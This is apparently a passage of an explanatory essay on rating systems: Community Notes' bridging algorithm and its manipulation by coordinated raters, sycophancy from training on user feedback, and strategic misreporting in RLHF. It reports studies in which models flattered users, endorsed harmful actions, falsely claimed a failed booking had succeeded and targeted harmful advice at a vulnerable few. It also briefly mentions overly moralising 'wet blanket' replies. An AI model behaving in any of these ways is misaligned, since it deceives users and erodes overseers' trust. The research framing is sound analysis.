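To check that the second dimension didn't just reflect which topics people rated, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without using any notes about COVID or Ukraine. Those positions still helped predict how the same people rated notes on both subjects. This is good evidence that a second kind of disagreement exists, though it doesn't prove that the disagreement is about institutions.

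X rarely publishes notes that divide people along this second line. Andreou and Sirivianos found that, among notes with at least 100 ratings that divided left and right least, X had published 71.5% of those close to neutral on the second dimension but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the notes in the second group may be less helpful. That group's i_n was low even in the model with two dimensions, so adding a dimension wouldn't get those notes published unless X also changed the publication rule.

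X would have to decide what kind of agreement to require. Requiring support from both ends of both dimensions would block more notes than the present rule, while accepting agreement across either dimension would let more through. Selvam and colleagues also warn that extra dimensions might capture differences in taste, such as whether people like humour in a note, and the algorithm would then reward agreement between people who differ only in taste.

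If every rater receives the tax break, adding dimensions to the model won't help, because the ratings contain no disagreement for it to detect. X would need raters who don't receive the tax break, or evidence from outside the ratings.

### Does bridging choose better notes than voting?

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the algorithm in surveys of Twitter users. Some participants saw a potentially misleading tweet on its own, while others saw it with a note. In December 2021, notes chosen by the old 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, and notes chosen by bridging made them 41% less likely. Democrats found the bridging notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen in other ways, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful.

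But the researchers used that survey to help choose between several algorithms, so the winner's results were probably partly luck. In April 2022 they surveyed 15,935 people, using only notes that the chosen algorithm had scored highly. These notes reduced agreement with the tweet by 26%, and the effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Weaker notes may also help explain the smaller effect, because the survey allowed notes that scored below the publication threshold. This survey didn't test the voting rule, so the evidence that bridging beats voting comes mainly from the first one.

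Twitter switched to bridging at the end of February 2022 and told contributors in a banner. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, including among those active in both periods. Division into opposing groups also fell on a separate measure, based on who rated whom favourably. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%.

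Bertani and colleagues suggest that people were marking more notes "not helpful" because it was an easy way to earn Rating Impact, a score X introduced in September 2022. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because their data ends that same month.

They also asked ten independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored 28.8 on average and the earlier ones 15.5, but a gap that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). The switch may have improved the notes, but this test was too small to tell. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out that other changes on the platform caused the difference.

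Note writing is still partisan under bridging. In the data that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed, 71% of notes fell on their writer's side of the left-right divide, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the algorithm is mainly selecting from partisan proposals.

### Helpful notes that never appear

Nobody knows for certain which unpublished notes on the real platform deserved to appear, so Truong and colleagues simulated raters and notes. This let them set each note's true helpfulness and count the algorithm's mistakes.

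In a simulation of ideal conditions, 2,000 honest raters each judged all 2,000 notes. The algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. A second simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings spread as unevenly as on X. Each rater judged less than 1% of the notes on average. Even with honest raters, the algorithm failed to publish over 40% of helpful notes, although the paper also gives a range of 30–40% for its simplest case. Sparse ratings probably explain much of the difference between the simulations, but the notes in the second also had a wider range of helpfulness.

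The algorithm did much worse under some conditions. When raters varied a lot in leniency, it left more than 80% of helpful notes unpublished. When the notes were highly partisan, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful. Both errors became less common when people mainly rated notes from the other side, which suggests that partisans' interest in their opponents' notes can be useful.

Agreement is also rare in the platform's own data. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, examined 1.8 million notes and found that raters agreed on whether to publish a note in only 11.5% of cases. Many of the other notes may not have deserved publication. But de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, reviewed 25 of the most heavily rated notes and judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and up to X's standards.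 X had published only two of those 11. Heavily rated notes tend to be contested, so this small sample can't show how often good notes fail overall.

Publication also depends on the topic. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27% of notes about scams, but only 6–7% of those about immigration, elections and the war in Gaza. Raters can agree more easily about scams because people of all political views dislike being cheated. On political subjects, the algorithm's results stay neutral partly because it publishes very few notes.

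Using the existing ratings better might reduce this problem. The current model accounts for raters' viewpoints, then gives every rater equal influence over a note's helpfulness score. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes giving more influence to raters whose ratings seem to track quality. On notes with many ratings, this method matched the current one's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. It also made targeted notes' scores harder to shift in simulated attacks.

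### What happens when raters act in bad faith?

Truong and colleagues next added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm stopped publishing helpful notes. When these raters targeted only notes with a particular viewpoint, they had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress every helpful note in that group, and other notes were almost unaffected. The proportion needed fell to as low as 5% when honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to viewpoint.

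The rater filter, which is based on agreement with the crowd, removed most of the bad raters while they were few. But once they reached about 12%, they had enough influence over the provisional labels to look reliable.

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which coordinated accounts get a weak note published by appearing to come from different sides. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at X's parent company, which gave them both a stake in the system's reputation and the access needed to fix it. Using real notes and simulated votes, they found that fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold, but none of the notes that scored low enough to be labeled "not helpful".

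They also showed that a "not helpful" vote can occasionally raise a note's score. A rater who wants a note published could therefore sometimes gain by voting against it, so the core model isn't strategyproof.

In response, X added a check based on ratings it requests. Contributors usually rate notes they come across, but X also asks some of them for ratings through notifications and a feed of notes that need attention. The algorithm now calculates a second score from these requested ratings. If it differs too much from the score based on all the ratings, the note can't be published. Coordinated accounts can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X sampled 1% of contributors for each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts.

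The lesson from assigned fact-checking is that a result is harder to distort when someone else decides who votes, and this check applies it to a platform where people choose what to rate. The check can stop a bad note from appearing, but it can't restore a good one that hostile voters have pushed down.

X has other protections that may help with both problems. It looks for groups of accounts that vote together suspiciously often, and can discard their ratings. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and holds back notes that then score too low. It also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, so a single opponent can't supply all the cross-party support.

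### What the simulations leave out

Both studies focus on the core scoring model. X's full system also includes the protections against abuse and separate models for particular topics and groups of users, and it uses the reasons people give for their ratings. Disrupting the full system could therefore take a larger share of bad raters than Truong and colleagues found.

The simulations also keep votes fixed after an attack. On the real platform, published notes attract more votes and can later disappear, which may undo a manipulation or remove an accurate note.

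Other simplifications may make the attacks look harder than they are. Truong and colleagues spread the bad raters randomly among the rest, whereas real campaigners can concentrate on a few posts. Selvam and colleagues approximated the minimum number of extra votes needed, so the true number may be lower.

De la Fuente and colleagues found no strong evidence that foreign influence operations had manipulated Community Notes effectively, but they did find influencers asking followers to vote against notes on the influencers' own posts. One, with more than 100,000 followers, had claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured. Within an hour of the influencer's appeal, a note correcting the claim received a surge of "not helpful" ratings and disappeared. Another influencer made 24 such appeals in 2024, and half of the posts no longer had visible notes when the researchers checked. It's difficult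 to prove that the votes caused each removal, as it is with the accounts that opposed notes on Conservative posts in the 2024 UK election.

### Meta, TikTok and AI note writers

Other platforms are adopting the same approach. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace third-party fact-checking in the United States with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, using X's open-source algorithm. Meta tells contributors in *Community Notes* that their past ratings are one clue to whether they have different views. TikTok has introduced a similar system called Footnotes, but kept its professional fact-checkers.

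Truong and colleagues report that Meta's programme produced about 15,000 notes in its first few months, and about 6% of them appeared publicly. TikTok had more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025. Outsiders found most of the problems described here because X publishes its ratings. Meta and TikTok don't publish theirs, so researchers can't check whether their programmes have the same weaknesses.

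In 2025, X began allowing approved AI accounts to propose Community Notes. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, these accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and their share reached 12.7% by the final month. X published 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes. The gap was wider on political subjects, at 15.8% compared with 5.7%.

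The AI accounts may have done better partly because they chose easier posts. Their notes also cited more sources, and raters praised the notes for being direct and neutral in tone. An AI writer has no party to defend, but the person who runs it might, and that person may also decide which posts it looks at.

People still do the rating, so their partisanship and any interests they share can affect what gets published. Most notes never get enough ratings for a decision, and AI can write new ones much faster than volunteers can rate them. The R Street Institute suggests directing raters towards notes by writers with a good record, which it estimates could nearly double the number of published corrections. That would save effort, but it would also give past raters more influence over which notes later raters see.

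If developers start training AI note writers on these ratings, the raters' biases could affect the writing too. An AI trained to win approval from both sides would be rewarded for avoiding one-sided language, but also for leaving out facts that both sides dislike. In the tax example, it might learn not to write a note on the misleading post.

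## What happens when people rate AI answers about themselves?

A bridging algorithm needs several people to rate the same note, but an answer in a private chat usually gets at most one rating, from the person who asked. Suppose two sisters fall out, and each describes the quarrel to an AI assistant. The assistant tells each sister that the other is entirely to blame, and each clicks the thumbs-up. The developer records two satisfied users, although at least one of the answers must be wrong.

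An outsider who read both chats would notice the contradiction but would know less than either sister about what happened. Users also know what they meant by the question, what they have already tried, and whether they wanted advice or sympathy. This knowledge makes them good judges of an answer about a spreadsheet formula, because all they want is a formula that works. Users who ask whether they behaved badly also have the best information, but they are rating a judgment of their own conduct.

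### How often models take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 AI models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with human advisers. The researchers counted how often replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear position.

In the version of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* published in Science (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of 3,027 general requests for advice. The models' average endorsement rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points. The researchers also collected 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Models endorsed the action in 47% of the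 replies that took a position. Most took none, so clear endorsements made up about a tenth of all replies.

The third set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which Reddit users had found the writer at fault, and the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. One writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder, the top Reddit reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o's reply called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

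The 51% is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks, because the models had to choose between two verdicts and a coin flip would have cleared half of these writers. Adding posts whose writers Reddit had cleared would show whether the models favour the user or just disagree with Reddit in both directions. The general requests are better evidence, because the models could answer them freely and people had answered the same questions.

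### Rating a verdict on one's own conduct

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people. In one study, 804 Americans each read one of four disputes from the forum and imagined being the writer. Reddit users had judged all four writers to be at fault, while GPT-4o's answers had cleared them. Participants read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the Reddit users.

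In the other study, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were, on average, when the AI took their side.

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
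|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the AI's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

Participants rated the flattering answers higher, even though those answers left them more certain of themselves and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the flattering AI more. Some praised it as objective or fair, about as often as people who had talked to the critical version praised theirs. They seem to have rated honestly, without realising that they were rewarding agreement.

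RLHF can magnify a preference as small as this 9% difference. In the study of real conflicts, the gain was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The published margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With that spread, a randomly chosen person who talked to the flattering AI would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 59% of the time. If 59% of raters also preferred the flattering answer in a direct comparison, the reward gap would be 0.36. With λ = 0.1, as in the earlier examples, training would multiply that answer's odds by nearly 40. This is only a rough conversion, because no participant saw both versions and developers don't train on this signal alone.

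### Was it the personal stake?

Ratings rose by 9% whether the conflict was real or imagined, so the research doesn't show how much of the gain came from people having a real personal stake in answers about their own conduct. The Science version adds a third experiment, in which 801 people read about imagined disputes and some were told that the reply came from a human. In that experiment, flattery raised quality ratings by about 15%, the largest gain of the three.

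That doesn't show that a real stake makes no difference, because imagining a role can create a stake of its own. It did for the people who imagined having worked ten hours and then decided what the work was worth. The two studies also differed in that one used a single written reply and the other a long chat.

Neither study had a neutral answer for comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so they compared only approval with disapproval. Participants may have liked the flattery, disliked the criticism, or both. In the study of real conflicts, the critical AI condemned participants whatever they had done, and nobody established who was at fault. A participant who had behaved well had good reason to give the critical AI a low rating.

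A better test would show the same chats to strangers and ask them to rate the AI. If users raised their ratings more than strangers did when the AI took the user's side, the difference would estimate the effect of judging an answer about oneself. Part of that difference could still come from users knowing more about the conflict, so the strangers would need as full an account of it as possible, ideally from both sides.

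### Outsiders overlook endorsement too

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that developers could solve the whole problem by asking people without a personal stake. In the study, GPT-5.6 replied to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post three times: once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

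The researchers distinguished between soothing people, offering them another way to see the situation, and endorsing their account of what caused it or who was to blame. Replies in both the friend and therapist roles were more soothing than the default. Replies in the friend role endorsed people's accounts more and offered fewer new perspectives, while those in the therapist role did the opposite.

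Two clinically trained raters and 94 members of the public then judged samples of the replies. Both trained raters identified the same 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of them (60%). With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The lay raters caught 86% of the soothing. They rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), so a developer who collected only helpfulness ratings would have learned little about which replies endorsed the user's account.

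These raters were reading about strangers, so they had no conduct of their own to defend. Replacing users with ordinary outsiders would remove the personal stake, but the outsiders would still fail to notice much of the endorsement in the AI's answers.

Trained raters are not a perfect standard either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two trained raters agreed at 0.80 about soothing but only 0.40 about endorsement. Chi and colleagues found that two AI judges' endorsement scores matched the trained raters' average fairly well, at 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the lay raters' average. However, AI judges may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the replies. Endorsement also isn't always a fault, because someone who has been mistreated may need to hear that they were.

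### From a thumbs-up to a trained model

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training on user ratings could go wrong in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from other AI models that played users. Some of these simulated users wanted approval for taking drugs or stealing, and rated the assistant highly when they got it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was encouraging them.

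Another simulated user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. A user could reward that lie without any vanity or self-defence, because they can't see what the assistant did. An outside rater who saw only the chat couldn't see it either.

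In a further experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The assistant learned to recognise them from clues in their descriptions and gave them harmful advice while treating everyone else normally. User feedback makes this targeting possible because the rater's own words are part of the prompt. A model can't adapt in the same way to a paid rater who judges other people's conversations. Standard sycophancy tests often missed the harmful behaviour because they didn't reproduce the clues that triggered it. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that training can produce this behaviour but not how often real users would reward it.

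The best-known case outside the laboratory began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

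Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. That trial couldn't provide an independent check. If users tend to reward agreement, a model trained partly on their ratings will also do well when the company asks users what they think. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically.

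OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI still considered the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

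### Sycophancy in 2026

Newer models flatter less, at least by their developers' measures. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate doubled from 9% to 18% when users pushed back against Claude.

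Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations in which users pushed back in similar ways, and had Claude produce two replies to each. A separate copy of Claude graded the replies against Anthropic's written principles, so no user judged an answer about their own relationship. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic made the test deliberately hard by having the new model continue real conversations in which earlier versions had already given in. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because other things changed too.

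In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had fallen markedly again between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising, had become slightly more common. A developer that measured only sycophancy could miss that increase. Users are well placed to notice such replies, though they may also call a reply harsh because it is true.

Endorsement remains common in other recent models. In the study of emotional support, the three forms of endorsement each appeared in 19% to 40% of GPT-5.6's replies. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's because the two teams used different definitions and conversations. Neither set of figures covers the models released in October and November 2026.

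### What outsiders can't see

Outsiders also make labelling errors, especially when judging what somebody felt or meant. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to share 729 of their own posts and mark the emotions they had expressed, choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Other people and five AI models then labelled the same posts.

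| Who labelled the posts | Share of the authors' emotions they found | Share of their labels that matched the author's |
|---|---|---|
| People of the same age group, gender and race | 29% | 38% |
| People who differed in at least two of these | 24% | 36% |
| AI models | 50% | 38% |

On average across the emotions, people who shared the author's background did slightly better than those who didn't, but they still missed most of the emotions authors said they had expressed. The AI models found more of these emotions without a higher share of wrong labels.

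Such a long list makes exact matches difficult. Some of the posters' labels may also have been wrong, since they were labelling posts up to a year old and some might have preferred to remember disappointment rather than jealousy. Li and colleagues treat the poster's label as correct by definition. That is reasonable for feelings, since nobody else has better access to them, but it wouldn't be reasonable for blame, because a user who knows best how angry they were can still misjudge whether the anger was fair.

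The same applies to an AI assistant's replies. If a grieving user asks for practical help with a funeral and gets three paragraphs of comfort, an outsider might admire the warmth, but only the user knows that it wasn't what they needed.

### Asking again later

Users recognise some of their mistakes once they have acted on an AI's answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user let the AI make a moral judgment or personal decision for them. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average.

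Ratings fell well below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted on such a decision. For example, some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say that it didn't sound like them and that they regretted sending it. But when users had adopted a false belief with Claude's help, their ratings stayed above average, probably because most still held the belief.

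The method partly produces the low ratings after regret, because the classifier often relied on expressions of regret to identify these cases. The data also includes only people who chose to leave a rating, and it can't show how any one person's opinion changed because Sharma and colleagues didn't ask anyone twice.

A developer could ask for a rating straight away and again a few weeks later. Anthropic has suggested interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude, which would also show whether they followed it. The second rating would pick up regret, but not a false belief that the user still holds. The second rating would also reflect luck, because someone who gets good advice about a job can still be rejected.

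Non-response could hide much of the regret. Suppose 30 of 100 users regret following an answer and are half as likely as the others to reply to a follow-up message. Regret would then appear in only about 18% of replies. Offering everyone the same payment for replying, whatever they say, might narrow the gap.

Some harms may never appear in the user's ratings. If an AI convinces someone that they don't owe a friend an apology, that person may be just as pleased with the answer a month later, and the friend who was waiting for the apology can't rate it. The effects may also build up across many conversations. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that sycophantic AI changes how people experience time with other people. A user is unlikely to trace this change to any one answer.

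### Which rater for which question?

A thumbs-up combines several judgments that different people are equipped to make. A developer could ask for them separately.

| Question | Who should answer | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did the answer address what the user meant? | The user, straight away | The user may be pleased by an answer that is false |
| Was the tone right for the user? | The user, straight away | The user may mistake disagreement for coldness |
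| Are the facts right, and did the assistant do what it claimed? | An outsider with access to sources and records | The outsider may misunderstand what the user needed |
| Did the user treat someone else fairly? | Several outsiders trained to recognise endorsement | They may have heard only one side |
| Did following the advice help? | The user, some weeks later | Luck, non-response or an uncorrected false belief may distort the rating |

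This division follows from the strengths and weaknesses of each kind of rater, but nobody has shown that training on separate ratings produces a better assistant. The division also depends on users answering honestly, and some may misreport their preferences to steer the model.

Outside review is hardest to arrange for the question about fairness. Outsiders would need the user's permission to read a private conversation, and people who have behaved badly may be less willing to give it. Developers could instead write fictional disputes with a full account from each side, then have the assistant advise both parties. Outsiders could check whether it told each party that the other was entirely to blame. People could also agree on how an assistant should handle such disputes before knowing which side they would be on.

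## Can raters steer a model by misreporting their preferences?

Suppose three raters help decide how cautious a model should be, on a scale from 0 (it answers everything) to 1 (it refuses anything risky). They want 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and the developer takes the mean of their reports. If all three are honest, the model ends up at 0.43. If the first rater reports −0.5 instead, the mean falls to (−0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.2, which is what that rater wants.

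Rejecting numbers outside the scale limits this manipulation but doesn't prevent it. The first rater can still lower the mean to 0.37 by reporting 0. The third rater could then report 1 to raise it again. If everyone reports strategically, the reports settle at 0, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The exaggerations roughly cancel here, but they won't when some raters exaggerate and others are honest.

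If the developer takes the median of the raters' reports, no rater gains by lying. When everyone reports honestly, the median is 0.5, and it stays there whether the first rater reports 0.2 or −0.5. That rater can move the median only by reporting more than 0.5, which makes the model even more cautious than they wanted.

However, the median doesn't reflect how strongly raters care. Suppose the first rater is a nurse who needs to check drug doses, and each step away from 0.2 hurts the nurse ten times as much as a step away from their own ideal hurts the others. Moving the model from 0.5 to 0.2 would make the nurse better off by 3 units and the other two worse off by a total of 0.6, but the median stays at 0.5. The developer could ask raters how much they care, but then everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

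### Raters who care about the finished model

Kleine Buening and colleagues study the same problem for models with many features. Every answer has a score on each feature, such as detail or warmth, and every rater has a weight for each feature. A rater's benefit from an answer is the sum of each score times its weight, which is a linear reward function. Honest raters label comparisons according to their true weights, with some random error, while strategic raters label as if they had different weights.

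A method is strategyproof in this setting if, whatever the other raters report, no rater can expect to get a final model that is better by their true weights by labelling according to false weights.

Raters can steer two existing methods for handling diverse preferences by misreporting their own. One of these methods, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximises the raters' total benefit. Suppose the first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The first rater can get B chosen instead of A by falsely reporting a weight of −1 on warmth.

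| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true benefit | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true benefit | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| First rater's benefit according to the false weights | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total the developer sees | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the benefit of whoever is worst off. The same lie also works against it if the second rater weights detail and warmth at 0.5 each. The first rater appears to get nothing from A, so the developer chooses B to protect them.

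In the worst case, a single strategic rater can ruin the model for everyone else. Suppose nine raters each give accuracy a weight of 1, and none of the ten raters cares about bullet points. Answer A is accurate and worth 9 in total. Answer B is inaccurate and full of bullet points, but has a feature worth 0.01 to the tenth rater. If the tenth rater claims a weight of 9 for bullet points, and B scores just over 1 on them, B appears to be worth slightly more than A. Choosing B then reduces the true total from 9 to 0.01. This works because the honest raters' preferences are mild and the developer allows weights as high as 9. It would fail if the others cared as strongly as the tenth rater pretends to.

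### What it costs to rule out lying

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that removing raters' incentive to misreport can greatly reduce the total benefit. With k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total, however much data the developer collects.

The proof uses a result about elections that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite established in the 1970s. If an election has at least three possible winners, voters can rank the candidates in any order, and chance plays no part, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

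Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this theorem by turning an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature. Each voter becomes a rater who gets a benefit of 1 from their favourite answer, slightly less than 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof training method would therefore also be a strategyproof way to run the election. By the theorem, such a method must either always follow the same rater's preferences or only ever choose between two answers.

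Both kinds of method can do very badly. Suppose the fixed rater likes A best and B second, while everyone else likes B best and A least. The method that follows the fixed rater chooses A, which is worth about 1 in total, although B is worth almost k. A method limited to two answers fails when all the raters rank both answers near the bottom.

Choosing at random doesn't avoid the limit either. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that can only choose between two answers. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite, but all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Letting a randomly chosen rater decide produces a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would produce 9.9. If there are enough other answers, the two-answer rules will rarely include the shared second choice.

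These examples are extreme, and a group that mostly agrees would lose much less. The limit also depends on raters being able to rank the answers in any order. The median worked in the caution example because each rater had an ideal setting on a single line and liked other settings less the further they were from it.

### A separate median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar restriction to build a method that comes close to being strategyproof, called the pessimistic median:

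- The developer estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own labels, along with a range of other weights that fit the labels nearly as well.
- For each feature, the developer finds the median weight across raters. Because each rater has a range of plausible weights, this produces a set of possible medians.
- The developer chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians in that set. This caution avoids relying on features about which the labels reveal little.

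The method assumes that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. In effect, raters hold a majority vote on each feature. A rater who wants more warmth can vote for it, but gains nothing by exaggerating how much they want it.

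Real answers involve trade-offs, which can make lying worthwhile again. Suppose A and B from the earlier table are the only possible answers, and three raters have these weights:

| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 3 | 1 |
| Second rater | 1 | 0 |
| Third rater | 1 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |

With these medians, A scores 1 and B scores 0.75, so the developer chooses A. The first rater prefers B, by 2.25 to 2. If that rater claims not to care about warmth, the median for warmth falls to 0 and B wins.

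Even when features are independent, the guarantee is approximate, because errors in estimating the weights can shift a median. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each rater labels, and κ is larger when those comparisons provide little information about the models that could result. Labelling four times as many comparisons halves this limit.

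The method also loses some of the total benefit. With k raters who each label n comparisons, the bound on this loss has one part proportional to √(d/k) and another proportional to k√(d/n), so adding raters reduces the first part but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each has to label four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing, which takes eight times as many labels in all.

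The first part of the bound shrinks only if the median weight gets close to the average weight as more raters join. That is reasonable to expect when preferences are spread evenly around the average. But if a fifth of raters give a feature a weight of 10 and the rest give it −1, the average is 1.2 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. Going by the median, the developer would remove the feature even though keeping it would produce more benefit overall, as in the example of the nurse who needed a less cautious model.

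### Ordinary RLHF as an election

The pessimistic median needs a separate set of weights for each rater, while standard RLHF pools everyone's labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this pooling is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. In RLHF, an answer's score depends on the average share of raters who prefer it to each other answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

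Voters can gain by lying in a Borda election. Suppose three of five raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. The two who prefer B can help it by falsely ranking C above A.

| | Honest | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring A to B | 60% | 60% |
| Share preferring A to C | 100% | 60% |
| Share preferring B to C | 100% | 100% |
| A's average share | 80% | 60% |
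| B's average share | 70% | 70% |
| C's average share | 0% | 20% |

B now has the highest average and gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters still prefer A to B. With λ = 0.1 and a starting model that produces A and B equally often, honest labels lead to odds of 58 to 1 in favour of A. After the lie, fitting the reward formula to the new shares gives odds of about 21 to 1 in favour of B.

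A developer could instead choose the answer that beats every other answer in direct comparisons, which is A in both columns. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists rules of this kind as a possible defence. This lie fails under such rules, but the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem means other lies could still work. Also, sometimes no answer beats all the others.

Pooled comparisons also hide how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention the grants less. That saves most users a little time but could leave poorer students without information they need to afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover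 the average benefit from comparisons alone. They propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. This can reveal where raters disagree, but not whether any are lying.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They prove that pooled RLHF is strategyproof under idealised conditions, in which raters label without random error, users ask the same mix of questions as in training, and the finished model chooses each of two options as often as a randomly drawn rater would. Raters who lied about A and C would then hurt themselves, because the model would sometimes choose C over A when they prefer A.

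Raters can steer a model by misreporting because ordinary training combines their comparisons into one score per answer and pushes the model strongly towards the highest score. A lie about one pair of answers can therefore decide which answer wins in another pair. A model that follows the preference of one randomly chosen rater on each question avoids this, but it can do very badly when a few people care a great deal about something and a large majority mildly disagrees.

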